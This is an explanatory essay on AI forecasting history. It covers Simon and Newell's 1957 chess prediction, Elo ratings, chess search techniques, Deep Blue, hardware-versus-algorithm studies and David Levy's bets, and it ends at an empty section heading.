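# How long AI took to beat chess champions and to handle idiomatic language, and what this teaches about forecasting

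## What was predicted, and what counts as reaching each milestone?

Computer chess and machine translation are two of the oldest projects in artificial intelligence, and both drew confident forecasts in the 1950s. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the prediction. Translation researchers, encouraged by a public demonstration in 1954, expected working systems within about five years. Computers slowly became able to translate plain prose, but for more than six decades they still failed on idioms, phrases such as "kick the bucket" whose meaning cannot be worked out from the separate words.

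Forecasters of AI still cite these two histories, some to show that experts promise too much too soon, others to show that machines can overtake people quickly once they come close. Either argument requires a starting date and an endpoint. There are several possible choices of both for chess, but there is no agreed endpoint for idiomatic language.

### The four predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Newell was co-author, and the journal *Operations Research* printed the text the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Within ten years, Simon told the diners:

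- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most psychological theories would be expressed as computer programs, or as descriptions in words of how such programs behave.

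He also told them what the forecasts were based on. In the extracts reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon describes a program that learned to tell one letter from another, and the theorem prover he and Newell had written with Cliff Shaw, later famous as the Logic Theorist. One computer designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications. Another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina. He could report only that several computers knew the rudiments of chess. He warned that successful programs of this general kind were "still very few".

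The chess forecast had the least evidence behind it. At about the time of the talk, a team at IBM led by Alex Bernstein wrote what History of Information, a reference site, describes as the first complete chess program, which could beat an inexperienced player. Newell, Shaw and Simon had their own program in 1958, but Simon later said that it played badly and lost to a "pretty bright" ten-year-old. Nobody had a series of measurements to extend, so Simon and Newell were extrapolating from a few years of quick progress on related problems.

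Simon also made a larger claim in the talk, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that he gave no explicit timeline for this, so nobody can mark it right or wrong. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote at the time that it was irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people.

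Simon never conceded much about his predictions. When Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, raised the rosy predictions of AI researchers, Simon volunteered his own. He said he had been "off by a factor of four" on chess, and that it would take 40 years rather than 10. He explained that he had expected such an exciting field to attract a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. The match took place three years after the interview, so this second forecast was correct to the year. In 1998, replying to a scholar who wanted a reference (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

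Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, says the 1997 result pleased Simon because a computer had won, but disappointed him because it had won mainly by brute force and not by the selective, rule-of-thumb search he thought people use. Gobet gives the error as "30 years rather than 10", which is probably a slip, since 30 years is the overshoot and the full wait was 40. A factor of four is the most generous way to describe the miss, because anyone who had planned for a computer champion in 1967 would have been 30 years too early.

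In 1994 Simon told Stewart that the other three predictions had all come true within the ten years, with only a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. But he had loosened the standard for music from what critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value to what was of "aesthetic interest". As proof, he said he had played unlabelled records of two computer compositions to several professional musicians, who told him they found them interesting. A "competent judge" had told him as much about the ILLIAC's music before the 1957 talk, so computer music had already met the looser standard when he made the prediction.

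The theorem prediction was similarly hard to judge. Amarel (1984), in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*, circulated the announcement of a new prize for a mathematical discovery by computer, and the organisers needed a committee of experts to define what would qualify. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reviewed the list forty years later. The closest match he could think of was a 1996 proof, in which software from Argonne National Laboratory settled a problem that the mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. The prediction required a computer to discover the theorem, but this program only proved it.

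Psychologists were even slower to take up computer simulation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, and found few papers on the subject in the 1960s. As late as 1969 the Center ran no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The idea spread once personal computers reached the laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he found this explanation of the slow uptake convincing, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the prediction had come true by 1967.

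Chess was the only prediction he admitted getting wrong, because no one could dispute that a computer had not yet beaten the champion. His predictions about music and mathematics were harder to judge, since musicians can disagree about a cantata and mathematicians about what makes a theorem important.

### Forty years or forty-nine?

Even so, what counts as fulfilling the chess prediction is open to some argument. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Sullivan pointed out that no recognised title was at stake, although almost everyone regarded Kasparov as the best human player. No computer has ever held the world championship, which is a contest between people, and Simon's clause about the rules had allowed for that. Carnegie Mellon University nevertheless counted the win. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000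 Prize*, the university paid out the award it had kept for 17 years for the first computer to beat a world champion.

By this measure, the wait was 40 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, because it uses a different milestone, the first time a program's rating passed the best human rating. To see how much the two milestones differ, one needs to understand the rating system.

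An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Take a player rated 2400 against one rated 2200. The gap is −200, ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 comes to just under 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from a hundred games and the weaker one about 24. With equal ratings each expects half. After a set of games, a player who has scored more than the formula predicted gains rating points, and one who has scored less loses them.

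Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the customary bands for stronger players, and AI Impacts the figures for weaker ones:

| Level | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Beginner | about 800 |
| Average player | about 1500 |
| Master | 2200 |
| International master | 2400 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 |
| The strongest champions | 2800 and above |

Kasparov's peak rating was 2851, and Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in May 2014. The human range in chess, from a beginner to the best human, is about 2,000 points. Under the Elo formula, a beginner would need to play about 100,000 games against a champion to expect one point.

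AI Impacts is right that the match does not show Deep Blue to have been the stronger player overall. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 is 58 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of a little under 60 rating points, but short matches are noisy. If half the games between two players end in draws, the formula implies that a player rated 50 points lower will still win a six-game match outright about one time in five. Over fourteen games, the length of the 2026 title match according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026), the weaker player's chance is still about one in six. Form and preparation also matter. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan judged that Kasparov had prepared poorly and did not understand the machine's weaknesses, though he thought a human defeat inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007".

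Human players can also hold the world title without having the highest rating. Gukesh Dommaraju went into his world title defence in November 2026 having finished last without a win at a tournament in Chennai in July, according to Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026). Carlsen, a former champion, was the top-rated player at 2804 in ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). A program could beat Gukesh in a match while being rated well below Carlsen.

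The 2006 date is also weak because it compares ratings from two separate lists. That year the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated a program called Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. The Swedish ratings are based largely on games between programs, whereas Kasparov earned his rating from the world chess federation, FIDE, by playing people. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and FIDE's rating regulations (2023) describe the scale as arbitrary. When two pools of players seldom meet, their ratings can drift apart, and Regan notes that this has happened between FIDE and national federations. A 51-point lead across two lists is therefore weak evidence for 2006 in particular, and programs could have passed Kasparov's level somewhat earlier or later.

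The starting date is also uncertain. AI Impacts begins in 1957 because a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a machine rated at about 800 in that year. The machine is presumably Bernstein's program, but Moravec appears to give no source for the number. AI Impacts also found a second graph, again without a source, that shows a machine above 1000 in around 1950, and it warns that none of this early material looks very reliable. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out how a general-purpose computer might be made to play, and counting from the birth of the idea in that paper would lengthen the interval further.

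| Counting from | To the 1997 match | To the 2006 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's paper, 1950 | 47 years | 56 years |
| Simon's talk and Bernstein's program, 1957 | 40 years | 49 years |

The fairest way to judge Simon and Newell's forecast is to count from their 1957 talk to the 1997 match, since they predicted that a computer would become champion and didn't mention ratings. For how long machines took to cross the human range, the better estimate is 49 years, give or take a few, counting from the first program of beginner strength, which also happened to appear in 1957, to the first one stronger than any human.

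Beating a champion in a match is a threshold milestone, which has either happened or not. Until it happens, it doesn't show whether machines are improving fast or standing still, and its date depends partly on whether a champion agrees to play and a sponsor pays. A rating changes by degrees, so a forecaster can plot it and extend the line. Regan observes that the builders of chess machines had few opportunities to challenge top players, and so had to forecast their machines' strength on the human rating scale. Simon and Newell had no such scale, because FIDE adopted the Elo system only around 1970.

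### When has a computer mastered idiom?

Simon mentioned language translation in the 1957 talk as one of the human activities that other research centres were working on, but he did not predict when machines would achieve it. Such a prediction would have been harder to judge than the one about chess.

Most phrases have compositional meaning, which follows by rule from the meanings of their parts. Someone who knows the words "kick" and "ball" understands "kick the ball" at first hearing. An idiom is a phrase whose meaning cannot be worked out this way. "Kick the bucket" means to die, and "spill the beans" means to let out a secret. Many idioms are harder still to interpret because they also have a literal reading. "He kicked the bucket" can mean that his foot hit a bucket.

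"Mastering" idiomatic language could mean at least five things. The most modest is recognising an idiom, such as telling that "spilled the beans" is figurative in "she spilled the beans about the merger" but literal in "she spilled the beans on the carpet". Another is explaining an idiom by stating its sense in other words. A computer can explain a well-known phrase by looking it up in a stored list, so a 1960s machine might have passed an easy version of this test while failing to notice when a phrase was meant literally.

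Translation is harder, because the other language may use a different image or none. Someone translating "kicked the bucket" into German has to choose between *den Löffel abgeben* ("to hand in the spoon") and the plain verb for dying. Using idioms aptly takes tact as well as an understanding of their meaning. "Kicked the bucket" is correct English, but it would be insensitive in a letter to a widow. The last milestone is passing for a native speaker, which means doing all of this throughout a long conversation without once sounding foreign.

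A system can have some of these abilities and lack others, and each comes in degrees. A program might explain nine out of ten common English idioms but very few in a language with little written text. Its score will also depend on who picked the phrases and whether the test sentences include literal uses. There is no natural pass mark, because native speakers do not know every idiom in their language and disagree about some they do know. Unlike chess, idiom has no champion for a machine to beat, and for most of the period nobody kept a running measure comparable to the Elo rating.

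The figure of more than six decades for idiomatic language depends on which milestone is chosen. It runs from the translation demonstration of 1954 to when language models, neural networks trained to predict text, began to cope with familiar idioms in widely spoken languages. The period would be shorter if the milestone were recognizing common phrases, and longer if it were passing as a native speaker in any language, which machines may never do.

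## Why did it take forty years to beat the world chess champion?

Progress in chess is much better documented than progress in handling idiom. Programmers published their machines' search speeds and tournaments supplied ratings, so anyone can estimate how much each improvement helped and whether a machine could have beaten the champion sooner. Much of the delay arose because each further move a machine looks ahead takes several times as much computation as the last.

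### How a program chooses a move

No computer can play chess by following every possible game to its end. A game starts with 32 pieces, and by 2017 researchers had computed perfect play only for positions with seven or fewer, in tables that take up 140 terabytes according to Regan. A program therefore looks a limited number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), estimates which side is better off in each position it reaches, and works back from those estimates to choose its move.

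The estimates come from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Most programs count in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop is typically worth between 300 and 350, a rook about 500 and a queen between 850 and 1,000. The formula adds or subtracts points for features such as an exposed king, a far-advanced pawn or pieces with many available moves. A total of +100 means the program's side is better off by about one pawn.

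Minimax is the rule for reasoning back. Suppose the program plays White and has two moves to choose from, and Black has three replies to each. After move A, the replies leave White at +100, 0 and +200. After move B, they leave White at −300, +400 and +900. The program assumes Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which makes A worth 0 and B worth −300. It therefore plays A, even though B would turn out better if Black blundered. A deeper search applies the same rule at every level, taking the highest value where White is to move and the lowest where Black is.

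Searching ahead in chess is hard because the number of positions grows so quickly. A typical position offers between 30 and 40 legal moves. At 35 moves each, a search of two plies (one move by each side) ends in 1,225 positions, and a search of eight plies ends in more than two trillion.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with far less work by skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move. In the example, the program has found that A is worth 0. It then finds that the first reply to B leaves White three pawns worse off. It can drop B immediately, because Black will never choose a reply that is better for White than that one. If the program had examined that reply last, it would have saved nothing. Programs therefore try the most promising moves first, using the results of a shallower search or moves that have just refuted similar lines.

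With ideal ordering, the program must still check every possible reply by the opponent, but it needs only one good answer to each. Two plies then multiply the work by about 35 instead of 1,225, so each ply multiplies it by an average of about 6, the square root of 35. Regan gives the same figure for the effect of good cutoffs alone.

| Depth in plies | Positions without cutoffs (35 per ply) | Positions with good cutoffs (6 per ply) |
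|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,296 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 million |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion | 2.2 billion |

Alpha-beta search makes an otherwise impossible eight-ply search manageable, but the number of positions to examine still grows exponentially with depth, so a machine has to run six times as fast to search one ply further in the same time.

Programmers added two other techniques early on. The first was to store each position's value in memory and look it up when the position recurred, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. The second was to search some lines deeper than others, because stopping every line at the same depth causes blunders. If the last move in a line is a queen capturing a pawn, the evaluation function counts the pawn and misses the recapture of the queen. Shannon pointed this out in 1950 and proposed extending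 such lines until the captures and checks run out. By the 1990s programmers were extending the critical lines a very long way. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) describes a system in which a basic search of 12 plies typically reached about 36 plies at its deepest point.

### From Bernstein's program to Deep Blue

Alan Turing wrote the first chess program in the early 1950s and carried it out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes over each move. A modern computer would need less than five thousandths of a second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), a study of how faster hardware improved chess programs and other systems. Bernstein's 1957 program ran on an IBM 704 mainframe.

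Chess programs improved little over the next nine years. Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, say that computers still played like raw beginners in 1966, when Richard Greenblatt wrote the program later called Mac Hack. It reached the bottom of Class C on the US federation's scale, a rating of about 1400, which is the level of a weak amateur. In 1967, the year by which Simon and Newell had expected a computer champion, it became the first program to enter a tournament, where it scored one draw and four losses.

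By 1976 the leading program was Chess 4.5, from Northwestern University. On a Cyber 176 supercomputer it played at Class A, a rating between 1800 and 2000. On its usual machine, which was ten times slower, it played more than a full class (200 points) worse. This was close to a controlled experiment, because only the computer had changed. A successor, Chess 4.7, took 1½ points from a match with the international master David Levy in 1978.

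Results like these changed how people built chess machines. According to Hsu and colleagues, it was clear by the late 1970s that the most effective way to improve a program was to use faster hardware and brute-force search, which examines all the legal moves instead of a selected few. The field took twenty of the forty years to settle on this approach, which eventually won.

Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a computer whose circuits did nothing but play chess. It searched about eight plies ahead and in 1982 became the first machine to play at master level, a rating of 2200. Cray Blitz reached about the same level on some of the world's fastest general-purpose supercomputers. Hans Berliner's Hitech, at Carnegie Mellon University, used 64 chips to generate moves, one for each square of the board, and in 1988 it became the first machine to pass 2400.

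Feng-hsiung Hsu, a student at the same university, fitted a move generator onto a single chip. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), he recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were made a thousand times faster. His machine Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, the first grandmaster to lose to a computer under tournament conditions, and it earned a rating of 2552.

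According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, IBM was interested in chess because beating a world champion would bring recognition. Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell joined the company in 1989, and that October Kasparov beat Deep Thought in both games of an exhibition match. The team used the result to work out how fast their next machine had to be. Kasparov was about 350 rating points stronger, and they allowed him another 200 because he had studied all the computer's published games. Each extra ply of search was worth 200 points, so to close the 550-point gap they needed three more plies. Each ply required six times the speed, so the new machine had to be 216 times as fast, searching about 150 million positions a second.

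An interim machine, Deep Thought 2, searched between three and five million positions a second and played at a rating close to 2600. The team learned from it that speed would not make up for every weakness. Some long-range chess knowledge had to be built into the hardware explicitly, so they gave the evaluation function two thirds of the area of their new chip. The new chip took more than three years to design and held over a million transistors, compared with about six months and 36,000 transistors for the old one. In 1995 the team was planning a machine with 1,024 of the new chips.

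The version of Deep Blue that won in 1997 had 480 chess chips and searched about 200 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, it could search about 36 billion positions. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, that is enough to search 13 or 14 plies deep, which agrees well with the 13 plies Moravec's chart gives for Deep Blue.

| Year | Machine | Approximate rating | Search |
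|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 | |
| 1966 | Mac Hack | 1400 | |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 on a Cyber 176 | 1800–2000 | |
| 1982 | Belle | 2200 | 8 plies |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 | |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2550 | 700,000 positions a second |
| 1991–95 | Deep Thought 2 | 2600 | 3–5 million positions a second |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2700–2850 | 200 million positions a second, 13 plies |

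All these ratings are rough, because a major version of a machine rarely played more than a dozen games against people under tournament conditions. The US Chess Federation calls any rating based on 25 or fewer games provisional.

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by 4 points to 2. Thompson and colleagues date its 1997 victory to 1996, possibly because it won one game that year.

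The moves do not show that Deep Blue improved greatly between its two matches against Kasparov. Regan had a strong later program, Rybka 3, analyse the games, and estimated from the quality of the moves what rating each player had performed at. Deep Blue's estimated rating was 2915 in the 1996 match, which it lost, and 2850 in the 1997 match, which it won. Kasparov's were 2610 and 2585, far below his official rating. The margins of error are about 200 points either way, and the method partly measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's, so the estimates don't establish that Deep Blue got worse. They do suggest that it was already strong enough to win in 1996, and that the different results owed a good deal to chance and to how Kasparov handled the occasion.

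### What an extra ply was worth

The IBM team's figure of 200 rating points per ply came from experiments by Ken Thompson. He set one copy of Belle to search a ply deeper than another, had them play a series of games, and converted the score into a rating gap. At shallow depths the deeper copy scored about 75%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 200 points. In a later series that Thompson ran with Condon, the benefit of an extra ply shrank once the search went beyond seven or eight plies.

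Games between copies of one program can exaggerate an improvement. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) gives an example from Stockfish, for years one of the strongest programs. In its developers' games between versions, version 13 came out 631 points ahead of version 3, but a rating list that compares many different programs put the gap at 379. Ken Thompson's figure held up better, however. Hsu and colleagues report that later play between different machines, and between machines and people, confirmed it.

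They also say the drop-off did not appear when faster machines arrived. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the level that Belle's results predicted for their speed. The team suggests several possible reasons, including that Belle's design did not suit deeper searches and that the newer programs were more selective about which lines to extend.

Experts disagreed about how strong a chess program could become by searching deeper. Berliner and his colleagues ran experiments and concluded around 1990 that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's result fell between these two predictions. Deep Blue won with somewhat less depth than Hsu's group had projected, but it played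 far below a 3400 rating. Its builders had added a great deal of chess knowledge as well as speed, so the match could not prove either side right.

Deep Blue's speed seems to have added less strength than the earlier figures implied. It ran nearly 300 times as fast as Deep Thought. At 200 rating points for each sixfold increase in speed, that should have added more than 600 points. Deep Thought was 350 points behind Kasparov, so Deep Blue should have been over 250 ahead and scored more than 80 per cent against him, but it scored 58 per cent. Six games are too few to tell how much of the shortfall was bad luck, but this is the sort of result we would expect if each extra ply added less strength near the top.

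Neil Thompson of MIT (not Ken Thompson, who built Belle) and colleagues made the broadest measurement. They collected ratings and search speeds for programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to one that played in the 2019 computer championship. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while computing power, measured in positions searched per second, grew by 38 per cent a year. Across the 31 programs with both figures, ten times the computing power went with a rating 242 points higher.

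The historical data agree closely with the Belle experiments. Searching one ply deeper requires 6 times the speed, so a tenfold increase in speed adds about 1.29 plies (6^1.29 ≈ 10). At 200 points per ply, that should be worth about 257 points, compared with 242 in the historical data. Hsu and colleagues also quote a rule of thumb that each doubling of speed adds 100 points, but this is less consistent. A factor of 6 is about 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per ply works out at only 77 points per doubling.

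A third estimate comes from a chart in Moravec's *Robot* (1998), where machines' ratings climb steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec attributes the rise to a handful of good ideas and "especially a ten-millionfold increase" in the move sequences that machines could explore. Ten million is seven factors of ten, so the gain of just over 1,900 points averages about 275 points per tenfold increase.

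Three different approaches thus give a gain of roughly 250 rating points for each tenfold increase in search speed. The rating therefore rose in a nearly straight line only because computing power grew exponentially.

### What a champion in ten years would have required

For Simon and Newell's forecast to come true, programs would have had to improve by 1,950 points in ten years, from about 800 (Bernstein's program) to about 2,750 (champion strength). That is 195 points a year, about five times the average of 37.6 they gained between 1957 and 2019.

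At 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, gaining 1,950 points takes about a hundred-million-fold increase. To achieve that in a decade, computing power would have had to grow more than sixfold every year. It actually grew by 38 per cent a year on average, or 25-fold over ten years, which is worth about 340 points. On that basis, a forecaster in 1957 should have expected a program rated about 1,140 in 1967. Mac Hack did better, at about 1,400, but was still about 1,350 points short.

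If chess computers had improved from 1957 at their long-run average rate, they would have reached champion strength after 52 years, in 2009. IBM got there twelve years earlier by spending heavily on special-purpose hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and fell once the champion had been beaten. The date of the match therefore depended on how much a large company was willing to spend as well as on the general progress of computers.

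Simon and Newell had no ratings to use in this calculation, but Shannon had described the exponential growth of the search seven years earlier. That growth should have made anyone cautious about extrapolating from a program that could barely play.

### Faster computers or better programs?

The calculation attributes the 242 points to computing power alone. Programs were also improving, and researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

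Thompson and colleagues attribute nearly all of the progress in computer chess to computing power. Differences in computing power account for 88 per cent of the variation in chess programs' ratings, and everything else, including better algorithms, accounts for the remaining 12 per cent.

Experiments with old and new programs give a very different answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and offered prizes of up to $10,000 to anyone who would carry it out. The first test runs a strong old program on a computer of its time and finds how little computing power a strong new program needs to beat it. The second test runs the new program on a modern computer and finds how much computing power the old program needs to catch up. The first test measures improvement at the task programmers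 wrote the old program to do, which was to play well on the computers of its time. The second also includes how well the new program uses a big computer, which the old program's programmers had no reason to work on.

Hippke had already tried half of this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, until its rating fell to Kasparov's 2850. It was then running at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 486 desktop computer sold in 1994. With 2016 software, an ordinary office computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke estimated the overall advantage of modern algorithms at two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress. He did not reduce the memory along with the speed, so the result may slightly overstate the modern program's advantage.

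Stockfish 8's advantage over Deep Blue is even larger. Hsu and colleagues estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 2,000 to 3,000 instructions to do what Deep Blue's chips did for each position. At 200 million positions a second, that is at least 400 billion instructions a second, about 6,000 times what Stockfish 8 needed to play at roughly the same strength. Deep Blue was an extreme case because its designers had traded flexibility for speed.

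Hippke also compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between those years, but the old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. With eight times the computing power, the old version gained 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap on the independent rating list, or 30 per cent of the gap using the developers' figure of 631. Hippke therefore credits algorithms with 50 to 70 per cent of the progress. The games lasted only about 30 seconds each, and he only presumes that slower games would give the same result.

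Hippke then tested an older program, Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, on the same modern hardware as Stockfish 13. Rebel lost so heavily that he needed 1,911 games to measure the gap. He estimated that faster hardware accounted for 23 per cent of the difference between Rebel on its old computer and Stockfish on a new one, and better algorithms for 77 per cent. Regan cites a similar test from 2014, in which a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times as fast.

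Computing gets 88 per cent of the credit in one study and 23 per cent in another partly because the 88 per cent includes some of the effect of better software. The figure is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight line drawn against computing power can reproduce. Software improved over the same decades as hardware, so programs with more computing power were usually also better written, and the line reflects both effects. A line drawn against the calendar year would probably fit the ratings nearly as well, although the passage of time doesn't itself improve programs. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that computing power's contribution implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Their measure of computing power also depends on software, because a better-written program can search more positions per second on the same machine.

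They tried to separate the trends by testing whether larger jumps in computing power went with larger jumps in rating. For chess the relationship was weak. In this test, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of only 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained just 3 per cent of the changes in rating. They point out that this is a harsh test, because programmers need time to make use of a new machine, and errors in individual ratings matter far more when one looks at differences. Faster hardware could certainly help, since Chess 4.5 gained over 200 points from a faster computer with no change to the program, but we cannot tell from the historical data how much of the 242 points came from better hardware.

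Experiments that swap hardware avoid that problem by changing one thing at a time, but their results depend on which thing changes first. Hippke's figures roughly illustrate this.

| | Mid-1990s desktop | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | about 2,700 |
| Stockfish | about 3,000 | 3630 |

The total gain is 1,215 points, and software's share of it depends on which change is counted first. Upgrading the computer first gains Rebel about 285 points, which leaves 930, or 77 per cent, for the change of software. Switching to Stockfish on the old computer first gains about 585 points, or only 48 per cent, which leaves 630 for the hardware. These shares are approximate because the Stockfish entries come from different versions and speeds of play. Neither order is the right one, because old programs make poor use of fast computers. A large part of the gain therefore came from having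 the new software and hardware together, and can't be divided fairly between them.

The reason is how programmers reduced the search. With alpha-beta cutoffs alone, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about 6. Later programs also search unpromising moves to a smaller depth, and they test whether a position is so good that the player could skip a turn and still be well placed. If so, they search that line little further. Both methods occasionally miss something, but together they bring the factor below 2. A search of 1,000 positions then reaches about 10 plies instead of 4, and a search of a billion reaches about 30 instead of 12. The extra plies are worth less than full ones because the program examines many of the lines only briefly, but the benefit still grows with the speed of the machine. This fits Hippke's finding that the advantage of modern software shrinks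 on very slow computers.

Simon said his forecast missed its date because too few people had worked on computer chess. Better software could not have made the forecast come true by 1967, because even Stockfish 8 needed 68 million instructions a second to play at Kasparov's level, and the fastest computer of 1967, the CDC 6600, managed only a few million. Simon's explanation is more plausible for the late 1970s, because the Cray-1 supercomputer, introduced in 1976, could execute roughly 80 million instructions a second. If the speeds of such different machines are even roughly comparable, hardware capable of beating the champion existed about twenty years before Deep Blue, but the program did not.

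More programmers might have closed some of that gap, but probably not all of it. As Regan notes, the developers of recent programs set the weights in their evaluation functions by testing them in a huge number of games, and the computers of 1976 were far too slow to play that many.

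## How well did experts predict the chess date as it came nearer?

For almost forty years after Simon and Newell's forecast, chess players and computer scientists kept predicting when a computer would become chess champion, with answers ranging from the 1980s to never. By the mid-1980s, forecasters could also extrapolate from chess computers' past ratings, so we can compare those who followed the trend with those who relied on their own judgement.

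Early on, chess players doubted that a computer could beat the best humans. Winter's *Chess and Computers* collects many of their statements. On Moscow television in 1963, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh said that in about 35 years scientists would be able to build a machine that could compete with masters and even grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, thought a machine could no more outplay a man than a mechanical composer could rival human fantasy. In a book published in 1963, Horowitz and Rothenberg expected people to keep the title "for centuries to come" unless someone built a fantastically fast computer. Bobby Fischer, who died in 2008, wrote in 1968 that a computer could become champion eventually, since it couldn't be as hard as getting a man on the moon, but he hoped it would not happen in his lifetime.

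### Levy's bet

Computer scientists were far more confident, and some of them bet money on it. In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, played John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI, at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy won, and McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

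In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that he was earning £895 a year, so he had staked more than half his salary. Seymour Papert of MIT later offered to bet that a program would beat him in five years. Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and gave him the original ten-year terms, for £250. The chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki joined for another £250, and in about 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500, bringing the total to £1,250.

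Michie raised his stake at a bad time. *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984) puts the best programs of 1974 just above 1600 on the US rating scale. Levy estimated his own strength on that scale at about 2510 in 1978. Programs therefore had to gain about 900 points in four years, after gaining about 200 in the seven years since Mac Hack's first tournament. Michie may have been counting on his own work, because he also bet that the program to beat Levy would be one he had helped develop.

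Levy won the bet in Toronto in August 1978, beating Chess 4.7 by 3½ points to 1½. He made quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He nearly lost the first game before drawing it, and lost the fourth after choosing a risky opening. Kozdrowicki never paid, but McCarthy sent his cheque with a letter saying he did not mind losing, because the progress had come from brute force rather than the intelligent programs he had expected.

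Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that he would last another five years, and won that too, by beating Cray Blitz. In December 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the score he had predicted. McCarthy and Michie had expected a computer to beat him within ten years, but it took 21.

Levy judged his own chances over the next few years well, but was much worse at predicting further ahead. In 1973 he dismissed an electronic champion as belonging "only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979 he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would become champion, he told *Omni* in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He gave no date, but he thought it almost inevitable that computers would be perhaps a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade, and that sheer computing power would then beat the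 best players.

That was far too optimistic about hardware. Levy said the top programs of 1979 examined up to two million positions per move. Ten years later Deep Thought, at about 750,000 positions a second, could examine 135 million in three minutes, roughly 70 times as many. Even Deep Blue's 36 billion, when it beat Kasparov in 1997, was only 18,000 times the 1979 figure, a much smaller increase than Levy had in mind.

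### The forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s

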